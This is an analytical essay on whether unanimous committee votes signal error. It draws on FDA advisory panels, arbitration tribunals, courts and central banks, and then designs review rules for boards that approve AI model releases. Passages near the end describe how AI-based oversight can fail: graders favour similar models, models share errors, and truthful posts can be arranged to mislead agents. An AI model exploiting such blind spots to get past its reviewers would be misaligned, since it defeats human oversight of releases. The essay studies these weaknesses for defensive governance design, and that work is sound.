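In two surveys of work teams published in 2001, Carsten De Dreu and Michael West found that teams with more minority dissent were more innovative, but only if their members took a large part in making decisions. They argued that dissent produces new ideas, which a team must discuss and adopt to benefit from them. A committee that records an objection and moves straight to the vote would skip that discussion.

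Even this benefit may not be general. Across 35 samples, Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.05 between task conflict and innovation, too small to distinguish from zero. They measured overall disagreement rather than minority dissent, so their result doesn't contradict De Dreu and West's. But a new idea can be worse than the old one, and neither result shows that dissent makes approvals or rejections more accurate.

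The best evidence that a wrong dissenter can improve accuracy comes from hidden-profile experiments. When nobody in a group initially preferred the best pilot, disagreement raised the success rate from 7 to 26 per cent. But because nobody in these groups started with the correct choice, the comparison could not show whether disagreement also leads people to abandon one.

Suppose 100 committees start in agreement and 80 of them are right. If a mistaken dissenter improved the other 20 as much as in the pilot experiment, about four more of them would reach the right answer. But if the dissenter misled only five of the 80 that had been right, overall accuracy would fall. An experiment could measure how often that happens by planting a mistaken dissenter in groups that begin with the right answer.

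## Checking the record of bodies that publish their votes

Some real committees publish their votes, so outsiders can compare decisions with what happened afterwards. These records can also show what happens when a committee changes the way it votes, and how informative dissent is when everyone expects it. No modern body with a public voting record appears to ban unanimous decisions, so the records can't show how a ban performs.

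### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult applications to sell drugs and medical devices. A committee usually spends a day hearing and discussing the evidence, then votes on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Until the middle of 2007, members voted aloud one after another and gave their reasons as they went, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. Since 1 August 2007 they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes only after hearing the result. The FDA decided against secret ballots because it wanted people to know which expert held which opinion.

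*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, compares meetings before and after the change. It uses transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016, at which committees voted on 1,091 questions. About 45 per cent of votes were unanimous under the old method and 26 per cent under the new one. After allowing for differences in the products, the questions and the members, the researchers estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent.

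A committee that worries about unanimity can therefore make it much rarer without blocking any proposals. Even under the new method, a quarter of the votes were unanimous, and a ban on all of them would have disrupted much of the committees' work.

The researchers also measured how varied the information in each meeting was. A computer program turned the words in the transcripts into points in a mathematical space, with words of similar meaning close together. The researchers treated a meeting's information as more varied the further apart its words lay. By this measure, discussions became more varied after the change. Members also shared speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions they addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent.

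The researchers' explanation is that members who can't wait to see how others vote have more reason to find out beforehand what the others think. They estimate that more varied discussion accounts for just over half of the fall in unanimity. But a hard case can produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote, without one causing the other. A wider range of words also doesn't prove that members brought up facts only they knew, which groups in the hidden-profile experiments needed to do.

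### Whether the advice got better

The researchers judged the quality of the advice by looking at 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, or if the FDA later added or strengthened a boxed warning, its most serious safety label.

| What happened after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted at the same time |
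|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| FDA strengthened an existing boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell, but only 11 drugs left the market. If the voting method made no difference, chance would put six or more of those 11 in the earlier group about one time in ten. The earlier drugs had also been on sale longer, so their problems had more time to appear. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for strengthened warnings showed a rise, but it was very imprecise.

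A committee may have been right to recommend a drug that later received a warning, because no trial could have revealed a side effect so rare. The measure also leaves out drugs that committees were wrong to reject. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, committees voted against 66 new drugs, and one year after the vote the FDA had declined to approve 58 of them, so nobody can observe how well those 58 would have worked in ordinary use. But committees recommended a similar share of drugs before and after the change (67 and 72 per cent), so greater caution probably doesn't explain the improvement.

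Every committee switched on the same day, so none still used the old method for comparison. The switch was also part of a wider effort to improve drug safety, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (2007), and the FDA was revising its rules on members' conflicts of interest around the same time. The conflict rules probably had little effect on votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports only a weak link between financial ties and votes for approval under the FDA's definition of a conflict, and a link in the opposite direction under a broader one. The rest of the safety effort is harder to rule out as the reason for fewer warnings.

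The mix of cases may have changed too. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites research showing that the FDA asked for outside advice less and less often between 2010 and 2021. If it kept asking about the hardest drugs, split votes would have become more common under any voting method. The *Management Science* researchers checked for gradual changes like this by looking only at the three years on either side of the switch and by comparing meetings with the same chair, and their main results held up.

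The published results do not show whether drugs with unanimous support caused more problems later than drugs that some members opposed. That comparison would be the most useful one for a committee considering a ban. Simultaneous voting may have improved the advice, but that would not mean unanimous recommendations are worse than split ones.

### How a little copying produces a lot of agreement

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the same change to estimate how often members followed earlier voters. Their data cover 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Their model assumes that some members rely only on their own judgement while others also learn from earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes to help estimate what members thought independently, and the order of the spoken votes to estimate how much earlier votes swayed them.

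They estimate that about half of the members were willing to let earlier votes influence them, but that only about 9 per cent of the spoken votes changed as a result. With about 13 members voting on a typical question, that is roughly one vote per question. One vote is enough to turn 12–1 into 13–0, so a small amount of copying can make unanimity much more common. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55 compared with 38 per cent).

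Newham and Midjord then simulated votes under both methods. When yes and no were equally likely to be right, voting in turn produced unanimity 25 per cent of the time and simultaneous voting 9 per cent. When yes was 80 per cent likely to be right, the figures were 43 and 29 per cent. Copying alone therefore produced a gap of 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the real votes (48 and 29 per cent). That leaves little for better discussion to explain, but the *Management Science* study attributes more than half of the change to discussion, so at least one of these estimates must be too high.

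The model also implies that committees are more often right when members vote at the same time, especially if each member's information is poor. Newham and Midjord calculated this using an assumed right answer and did not check the votes against how the drugs turned out.

Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that later voters simply copy earlier ones. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. But the study included only split votes, so it left out every meeting where the later voters all went along with the earlier ones.

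### Fear of blame and the freedom to keep asking

Members whose votes are public may also worry about blame. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) gives the example of Posicor, a blood pressure drug that led to more than 140 deaths. Newspapers singled out the committee members who had voted for it, although the whole committee had made the recommendation.

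In their model, this makes large committees too cautious. A member who votes yes risks the same blame on a committee of any size, but the vote is less likely to matter on a large one. If every other member is equally likely to vote yes or no, one vote decides the result 38 per cent of the time on a committee of five and 16 per cent on a committee of 25. Members who want a good drug approved are tempted to vote no and leave the risk to their colleagues. In the model, a large enough committee almost always rejects the drug, even if its members fear blame only slightly. The exception is a committee that requires unanimity and whose members share their evidence first, because nobody can then leave the blame to colleagues, as in Breitmoser and Valasek's experiment.

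The evidence from real votes is weak. Across 174 FDA votes between 2008 and 2013, each extra member was associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points in the share voting yes. When Midjord and colleagues accounted for differences between committees, the drop shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The FDA also invites additional experts to consider particular drugs, so larger meetings may have harder cases.

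Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, studied discussion instead. They used transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how cautious members were and how much they learned from questioning the FDA and the company. They then calculated how often each committee would eventually give the right advice. The estimate was above 80 per cent for seven of the fifteen committees and below 50 per cent for four. Each of those four did very well on either good products or bad ones but poorly on the other kind, mainly because of its members' preferences, not worse information. These figures are also model estimates, not counts of products that turned out well.

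In the same model, cutting the time for discussion generally made the advice much less accurate. Canen and Iaryczower also found that most committees behaved as if discussion could end only when every member was ready to vote, even though the recommendation needed only a majority. A lone doubter on such a committee can keep asking questions but cannot block the proposal.

### When everyone expects a dissent

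Unlike FDA members, who choose for themselves whether to dissent, some arbitrators are under pressure to do so. When a foreign investor brings a claim against a government under an investment treaty, a tribunal of three arbitrators usually hears the case. The investor appoints one, the government appoints another, and the third presides. Two votes are enough for a decision, called an award, so a dissent doesn't change the result.

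*Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015) describes van den Berg's 2009 survey of about 150 published awards and decisions. In 34 of them, or 22 per cent, an arbitrator appointed by one of the parties wrote a separate opinion. Van den Berg put the rate in commercial arbitration at only about 8 per cent. In all 34 cases, the opinion came from the losing party's arbitrator. If the winner's arbitrator had been just as likely to write one, the odds of this happening by chance would be about one in 17 billion. Van den Berg feared that parties had come to expect a dissent from their arbitrator whenever they lost, which he called "mandatory dissent".

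Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, reply that 78 per cent of the cases had no dissent, and that the dissent rate had fallen to 12 per cent in 2010. They compare this with a rate of 62 per cent at the US Supreme Court. In their view, a dissenting arbitrator usually shares the outlook of the party that appointed them, because good lawyers choose someone whose views suit their client. They also think that the prospect of a dissent can make the majority give better reasons, and that a losing party may accept an award more easily if one arbitrator took its arguments seriously.

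Van den Berg answers that the parties to a Supreme Court case don't appoint the judges, and that a shared outlook might explain some of the dissents but not all. He also doubts that dissent improves awards in practice. Some arbitrators show their colleagues a draft dissent, wait for the majority to respond to it in the award, and then publish an entirely different opinion.

Later studies found a weaker pattern. *A question of impartiality* (Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, 2020) examined 117 dissents and found that arbitrators on the losing side dissented about three times as often as the others. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) covered cases completed by 2022 and found dissents in 14 per cent of them. In their first dissents, arbitrators appointed by investors favoured investors 70 per cent of the time, and those appointed by governments favoured governments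 76 per cent of the time. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that differences in the cases, or in how researchers classify opinions, may explain why van den Berg found no exceptions.

"Mandatory" is too strong, since most losing arbitrators sign the award. But it doesn't matter much to an outsider whether a dissenter is loyal to a party or sincerely shares its outlook, because in both cases the outsider could have guessed which side the arbitrator would take before anyone presented evidence.

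An invented example shows how much less informative a dissent is when it comes from a partisan arbitrator. Suppose one award in five is wrong. An independent arbitrator dissents from 60 per cent of the wrong awards and 10 per cent of the right ones, so a dissent raises the chance that the award is wrong from 20 to 60 per cent. A partisan arbitrator whose side has lost dissents from 90 per cent of the wrong awards and 80 per cent of the right ones, so a dissent raises the chance only to 22 per cent. If the partisan always dissented after a loss, the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

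Agreement is more informative than dissent here. If the partisan arbitrator signs an award against their own side, the chance that it is wrong falls to 11 per cent. Most investment awards are unanimous, and a ban on unanimity would throw out these awards even though the loser's arbitrator accepted the result. Some may be compromises, with the arbitrator agreeing in return for a smaller payment, but a committee with members from opposing camps should still be especially reluctant to treat unanimity as a warning.

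Dissenting may also affect an arbitrator's career. Peinhardt and Miller followed 472 arbitrators through 4,472 appointments. After an arbitrator's first dissent, an appointment was 28 percentage points more likely to be as a government's arbitrator, 11 points more likely to be as an investor's, and 17 points less likely to be as tribunal president, a job that calls for a reputation for neutrality.

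Peinhardt and Miller conclude that parties are more likely to choose dissenters again. But their analysis covers which of six roles a person had in each case, not how many cases they got, so the changes across the roles add up to zero. Dissenters' work moved towards party appointments, but they may not have had more work overall. Arbitrators who mainly take party appointments also have more occasions to dissent, since presiding arbitrators rarely do.

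No one in this debate has checked awards against an independent standard of correctness, so the evidence concerns impartiality more than accuracy. Also, not every dissent comes from a considered view of the law. At a discussion reported in Wolters Kluwer's *2025 LIDW* (2025), practitioners said that some arise from friction between arbitrators or from differences in how well they know the case file.

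### Appeal courts and central banks

Appeal courts seem to offer a better test, because a higher court sometimes overturns their rulings. If unanimous rulings are suspect, higher courts might overturn them more often than split ones. But judges also have reasons to dissent or keep quiet that have little to do with whether a ruling is right.

Peinhardt and Miller review research on American courts that describes several of these reasons. Federal appeal judges dissent less when their court has a heavy caseload and more when its judges differ in ideology. Some seem to dissent to alert a higher court, and those hoping for promotion to the Supreme Court dissent more often. Elected state judges tend to suppress their dissents in death penalty cases, where voters might punish them. A court may therefore rule unanimously because it is busy or because its judges fear voters. A unanimous ruling may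 not even reflect the judges' votes. Mosk and Ginsburg (1999), in *Dissenting Opinions in International Arbitration*, note that Chief Justice John Marshall delivered nearly all of the early Supreme Court's opinions as unanimous, including some he had voted against.

Dissents can also distort the record of reversals by drawing a higher court's attention. Suppose an appeal court issues 10,000 unanimous rulings and 1,000 split ones, and 10 per cent of each are wrong. The higher court reviews 1 per cent of the unanimous rulings and 10 per cent of the split ones, and overturns every wrong ruling it reviews. It will overturn 10 rulings of each kind, which is 0.1 per cent of the unanimous rulings and 1 per cent of the split ones. Split rulings will appear to be wrong ten times as often as unanimous ones, even though the two kinds have the same error rate.

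A reversal shows only that a higher court disagreed, and a ruling that survives may still be wrong. Justice Harlan was the lone dissenter in 1896 when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains. Mosk and Ginsburg describe how his opinion helped form the basis for the 1954 ruling that ended segregation in American schools. Until then, anyone counting reversals would have scored the majority as correct.

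Central bank votes can be checked against later events sooner. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members and publishes how each one votes on interest rates. In 2004, the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found that the committee's dissents helped to predict later rate changes. When a minority wanted a higher rate than the majority chose, the committee was more likely to raise rates afterwards.

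The dissenters may have noticed something before their colleagues did, but a rate rise the next month doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake, because new information may have arrived in between. Central banks also tend to move rates several times in the same direction, so a member who always wants to go one step further will often look far-sighted. To judge the votes, researchers would have to estimate what inflation and employment would have been under the rate the dissenters wanted.

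### Why hard cases mislead

The most serious problem in comparing unanimous decisions with split ones is that the cases may differ in difficulty. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA followed 97.4 per cent of unanimous recommendations and 81.8 per cent of majority ones. This gap may reflect the strength of the evidence in each case rather than the reliability of unanimous advice. When the evidence for a drug is overwhelming, committee members are likely to agree with each other and the FDA is likely to agree with the committee. Both kinds of disagreement become more common when the evidence is mixed.

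In the following invented record of 1,000 decisions, half of the cases are easy and half are hard.

| | Unanimous decisions that were wrong | Split decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 20 of 400 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Hard cases | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All cases | 60 of 500 (12%) | 124 of 500 (25%) |

Split decisions are more reliable than unanimous ones in both easy and hard cases, but they are wrong twice as often overall because most of them concern hard cases. The bottom row alone would suggest that dissent does harm. The bias would also hide a shared failure, since the many easy cases would make the committee's unanimous decisions look safe.

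Canen and Iaryczower found that preferences within an FDA committee varied substantially from case to case but relatively little among members considering the same case. A split vote may therefore be better evidence about the product than about the members.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing cases of similar difficulty, if someone rated the difficulty before the vote. For example, Newham and Midjord accounted for whether the FDA's own reviewers had been favourable. But such ratings are rough, and members may see problems that the rating missed. Appeal courts that assign judges at random offer a better comparison, because panels with and without a likely dissenter hear equally difficult cases on average. This comparison can show the effect of having a potential dissenter, but not the effect of banning unanimous decisions.

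A regulator with many committees could test a ban in the field by choosing half of them at random and sending their unanimous approvals back for review. The trial could take far too long if it had to wait for serious mistakes to emerge. About 5 per cent of the 215 approved drugs in the FDA study later left the market. A trial would need about 900 approved drugs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 2.5 per cent. The FDA's committees supplied 215 in 18 years, so at that rate the trial would take about 150 years.

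## Setting the rules of a board that oversees AI systems

Companies and governments have set up several boards to oversee AI, and none appears to ban unanimous decisions. These boards are especially vulnerable to shared failures because members may depend on one company for their seats and evidence. The worked example below suggests that a 7–0 vote to release an AI model should usually trigger a review by outsiders with their own evidence, rather than automatically block the release.

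### How existing boards decide

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what Facebook and Instagram remove or leave up, publishes detailed rules. It judges posts and policies, not AI models, but other companies could copy its procedures. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), a panel tries to reach a consensus and decides by majority if it can't. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) assign five members to a standard panel, mostly at random, and forbid them to abstain. The published decision includes any dissenting views but does not name the panel members.

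Panels do sometimes split. *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* (Kayyali, 2025) criticised a majority decision that let two videos about transgender people stay up.

In standard cases, the whole board sees the panel's draft before it becomes final, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. This resembles return for review, except that other members' doubts about the decision trigger it, whether or not the panel was unanimous.

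The other two company bodies in the table disclose less about how they vote.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The board nominates them, and a body that Meta set up appoints them | The trustees, after consulting the company | OpenAI's nonprofit board |
| Voting rule | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Not public in early October 2026 | A majority, unless its own rules require more |
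| Published dissents | Yes, without names | No duty to publish them | Not routinely |
| Power | Decisions on posts bind Meta, but policy advice does not | Elects most of the company's directors and advises on major decisions | Can halt a release |

Anthropic's trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and they elect four of the company's seven directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company chose the first trustees. On 7 October 2026, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how the trustees vote.

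Anthropic's trustees do not vote on each new model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

Anthropic's board of directors also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If a committee of two decides by majority, both members must vote for a proposal to pass it, so a ban on unanimous decisions would prevent it from passing any proposal.

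At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe to release. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can overrule that decision. According to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

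The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had delayed releases. The table lists the committee's voting rule as a majority because that is the default for board committees under Delaware law.

The two main public bodies don't approve releases of AI systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI companies. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, and the Commission then decides whether to act. The Act leaves the procedure for issuing alerts to separate rules. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel, whose 40 members it appoints on the Secretary-General's recommendation. This panel summarises research and does not tell governments what to do.

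A ban would apply to few decisions in either case. An EU alert is closer to a vote against release than a vote for it, and agreement among all the experts is not a good reason to discard a warning.

### Two boards that broke down

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees objected to one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

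Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that met regularly and disagreed openly. In 2022, the board voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to protect schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

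Banning unanimous decisions would not have helped either board, because Google's council never voted and Axon's board was already split and did not support the proposal. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier treat a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources as separate choices. A ban changes only the decision-making, but Google's council failed over its membership and Axon's board lacked the power to stop the company.

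### What could sway every member at once

A company that picks a board's members may pick people who already agree with it. Those members may also hope for another term or a job. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of Anthropic's trustees left in August 2026 to become the company's head of global affairs. The move does not show that he lacked independence as a trustee, but if members can expect such jobs, they all have the same reason to avoid annoying the company.

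A waiting period before members can join the company would weaken that incentive. Meta's board has a different protection, which bars its trustees from removing a member for how that member decided a case.

Relying on one set of evidence may be a bigger problem. Suppose four in five of the models that a company wants to release are sound. The company's safety tests pass every sound model, but also pass one unsound model in ten. A model that passes still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being unsound. If all seven members of a board rely on those test results alone and vote for release, the chance stays at 2.4 per cent.

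A second set of tests with the same error rate but unrelated blind spots would reduce the chance to 0.25 per cent. If the second set missed half of the problems that the first had missed, the chance would be 1.2 per cent. In both cases, adding a second source of evidence reduces the chance more than having extra people read the first one.

A board may not get all the information it asks for. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. Meta gives its board's panels the case history and the policy reasoning, though the panels can also consult outside experts.

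Confidentiality makes a shared mistake harder to catch. If members may not show the file to anyone else, a specialist who would have noticed the missing test never sees it. Staff who know about the problem may also be afraid to mention it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, told the company's safety committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That is one side's account of a dispute, but a board that heard only from managers could not tell whether it was true.

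### When members ask the same AI models

Board members may ask an AI model to summarise hundreds of pages of test results. If they all use the same model, their summaries may all leave out the same warning. Using different models helps only if those models make different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two wrong answers chosen at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Kohli's nine models, described earlier, also shared far more errors than independent judges would.

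The same problem affects AI models that grade other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them. If a company uses an AI model to grade its safety tests and board members use a similar one to read the results, the second model may repeat the first one's errors.

A file can also mislead without containing a false statement. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful social media posts to suggest rumours that no single post established. They ran 14 models five times each on the same posts, and 12 accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time.

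In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. All five runs accepted the claim that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. Another model then reviewed the five reports alongside the posts and also accepted the claim. Across the experiment, more than half of the rumours passed both a majority vote and this kind of review.

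The arrangement of the posts made a large difference. Models accepted 77 per cent of the rumours about that attack when several AI agents had written, ordered and revised the posts, but only 27 per cent when one agent had produced them from a single prompt. A company's release file could mislead in the same way, even by accident, if every chart is accurate but the selection suggests a conclusion that none of them supports.

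The experiment used copies of one model at a time, so it is weak evidence of how different models or people would vote. None of these studies tested a board whose members use AI models to prepare.

### How a seven-member board could decide

Suppose a company asks a board of seven whether to release a new AI model, and the board considers a false approval much worse than a false rejection. The following procedure uses the earlier findings where they apply, but nobody has tested it as a whole on a real board.

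Each member first reads the file alone and sends a private vote to a secretary who does not work for the company. Members also write down the probability that the model is safe enough to release, and list the evidence they relied on and any AI model that helped them read the file. Asch's experiments support voting in writing, but the recommendation to ask for probabilities and sources is an inference.

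The secretary then circulates the sources without the votes. Members may find that all seven relied on the company's cybersecurity tests and that nobody looked closely at the biology results. For each important safety claim, the board should ask which result directly supports it.

This step is also an inference when applied to people, but some evidence from AI models supports it. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported a claim. Giving its assessment to four models raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

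In the discussion, the chair asks for facts before opinions. Experiments suggest that this would bring out more of what individual members know, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weaker. The board should also question the testers without their managers present. This recommendation is an inference from the risk that staff will be afraid to speak. If nobody objects to the release, the chair can appoint a person or a language model as critic, though the evidence for both is mixed. A model from a different company than the one members used to read the file would be a sensible choice, but the two models may still make some of the same errors.

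The members then vote again, at the same time, and explain their votes afterwards. The FDA's switch to simultaneous voting gives this step some support. The board publishes the count and the reasons on each side without names, as Meta's board does with dissents. Anonymity might make members of an AI board more candid, but this is an inference.

Any rule triggered by unanimity should apply to the first private vote, not the final one, because members may have good reasons to agree after discussion. Both this recommendation and the rule that a 7–0 vote against release should stand are inferences from the mathematics.

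### What a 7–0 first vote should trigger

The board could ignore a 7–0 first vote for release, reject the proposal automatically, or send it to outside reviewers. Comparing these options requires some assumptions, and none of the following comes from data on real boards:

- Out of 1,000 proposed releases, 800 are sound.
- In nine meetings out of ten, members judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time. In the tenth, a shared failure makes all seven vote for release whether or not the model is sound.
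- The final decision follows the majority in the first vote, unless the unanimity rule changes it.
- The outside reviewers are three people with test results of their own. They judge independently, are each right 70 per cent of the time, and decide by majority.
- A false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection.

| | Majority rule | Automatic rejection of 7–0 | Outside review of 7–0 |
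|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 43 | 23 | 27 |
| False rejections | 91 | 230 | 121 |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 74.7% | 85.2% |
| Total harm, counting a false rejection as 1 | 518 | 457 | 391 |

(The last row uses unrounded figures.)

The board votes 7–0 to release 159 models, and 139 of them (87 per cent) are sound. After a 6–1 vote for release, 99.6 per cent are sound.

Automatic rejection does less harm than majority rule here, but only because approving an unsound model does so much harm. It stops every model that the board approved unanimously, 20 unsound and 139 sound. The outside reviewers stop 16 of those unsound models and only 30 of the sound ones.

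The board could also require five votes for release instead of four. With no special rule for unanimity, this reduces the harm only from 518 to 506, because it doesn't prevent release in the failed meetings, where all seven members vote yes. Requiring five votes and sending 7–0 results to outside reviewers reduces the harm to 379.

The best choice depends on how much more harmful a false approval is than a false rejection. Each figure in the next table shows how many times as harmful a false approval must be before the first option does less harm than the second. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

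| | Automatic rejection beats majority rule | Outside review beats majority rule | Automatic rejection beats outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 7 | 1.9 | 25 |
| Shared failure in 1% of meetings | 36 | 9.9 | 130 |
| Members are each right 90% of the time | 21 | 5.8 | 77 |
| Shared failure affects only unsound models, 10% of the time | 3.3 | 0.9 | 12 |

As in the earlier examples, interfering with unanimous votes does more harm when shared failures are rare or members are very reliable. The case for outside review is strongest in the last row. That row fits a board that relies on incomplete tests, because a test that misses a danger can mislead the board only about a model that has that danger. In this row, a 7–0 vote lowers the chance that the model is sound from 80 to 77 per cent.

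Automatic rejection is better than outside review only when a false approval is at least 12 times as bad as a false rejection. A board that fears a catastrophe might well judge false approvals to be that bad. But such a board should also stop approving models on a 4–3 vote, because under the original assumptions a model approved by that margin has almost a 10 per cent chance of being unsound.

### Who should do the review

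The benefit of outside review depends on the reviewers having evidence that the board lacked. If they read the same company file and are misled by the same things as the board, they would stop almost none of the 20 unsound models but still reject about 13 sound ones, which is worse than having no review.

Outside testers who work inside AI companies might provide that evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI systems. They assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, their safeguards and the systems that monitor them. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

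These testers still depend on the company for access. If the board relied on one tester's report in its first vote, it should ask a different tester to do the review. The reviewers should not know how the board voted, because knowing that seven experts agreed could sway them too.

A board could agree on a list of reviewers and pay for them before any particular model comes up. Otherwise, after a 7–0 vote, the company might offer to find a reviewer quickly, and the board would again be relying on people the company had chosen. Meta's board is a partial precedent, since it can commission its own research and consult outside experts without asking Meta to choose them.

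### The case against the rule

Review takes time, and a company will resent the delay if its rivals are about to release their own models. Under the original assumptions, the board would send back about 16 per cent of proposals, or one or two a year if it considered ten. If each member were right 90 per cent of the time, the board would send back 44 per cent. It could exempt minor updates and urgent security fixes.

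Delay may do less harm than it seems to. If a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, outside review still does less harm than automatic rejection as long as delaying a sound release is less than about 60 per cent as harmful as refusing it. Outside review also does less harm than majority rule unless a delay is worse than a refusal, which might happen if the company gave up on the release while it waited.

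Token dissent is harder to deal with. A member who wants to spare the company a review can vote no in the private first vote and yes in the final one. The member loses nothing by doing this, because the first vote doesn't decide the release. If one member always did it, no proposal would go to the reviewers, and the result would be the same as under majority rule.

Requiring a written reason for each vote would make token dissent a little harder, but the member could easily find some fault with a new AI model. The board could also send a random tenth of its other approvals to the reviewers. Under the original assumptions, that would add about 59 reviews per 1,000 proposals. It would catch few of the unsound models that a token dissenter had helped get approved, but over time it would show whether unanimous approvals fail review more often than split ones. No existing board seems to have collected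 that information.

Some members may want new models released more than the public does. Kattwinkel and Winter's penalty for unanimous votes could help in theory, but only if members cannot discuss the proposal privately, and a board that has to understand a complicated AI system can't rule out such discussions.

The company may also ignore the result, as Axon did. If it overrules half of the reviewers' objections, the review keeps only about 8 of the 20 unsound models off the market, instead of 16. If the company may release a model during the review, the review may prevent nothing. The rules therefore need to delay release during the review and specify who can end the delay.

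Companies can write such rules. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission when deciding on safety and security. However, Stokel-Walker notes that many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, although Kolter does not.

Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Replacing directors is also a slow way to stop an imminent release.

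If a company won't give its board the power to delay a release, it could at least promise to publish the board's advice and its own reasons for rejecting it. Meta must respond publicly to its board's policy recommendations even though it doesn't have to follow them. Publication would let outsiders see when a company had overruled a warning, though perhaps not until after the release.
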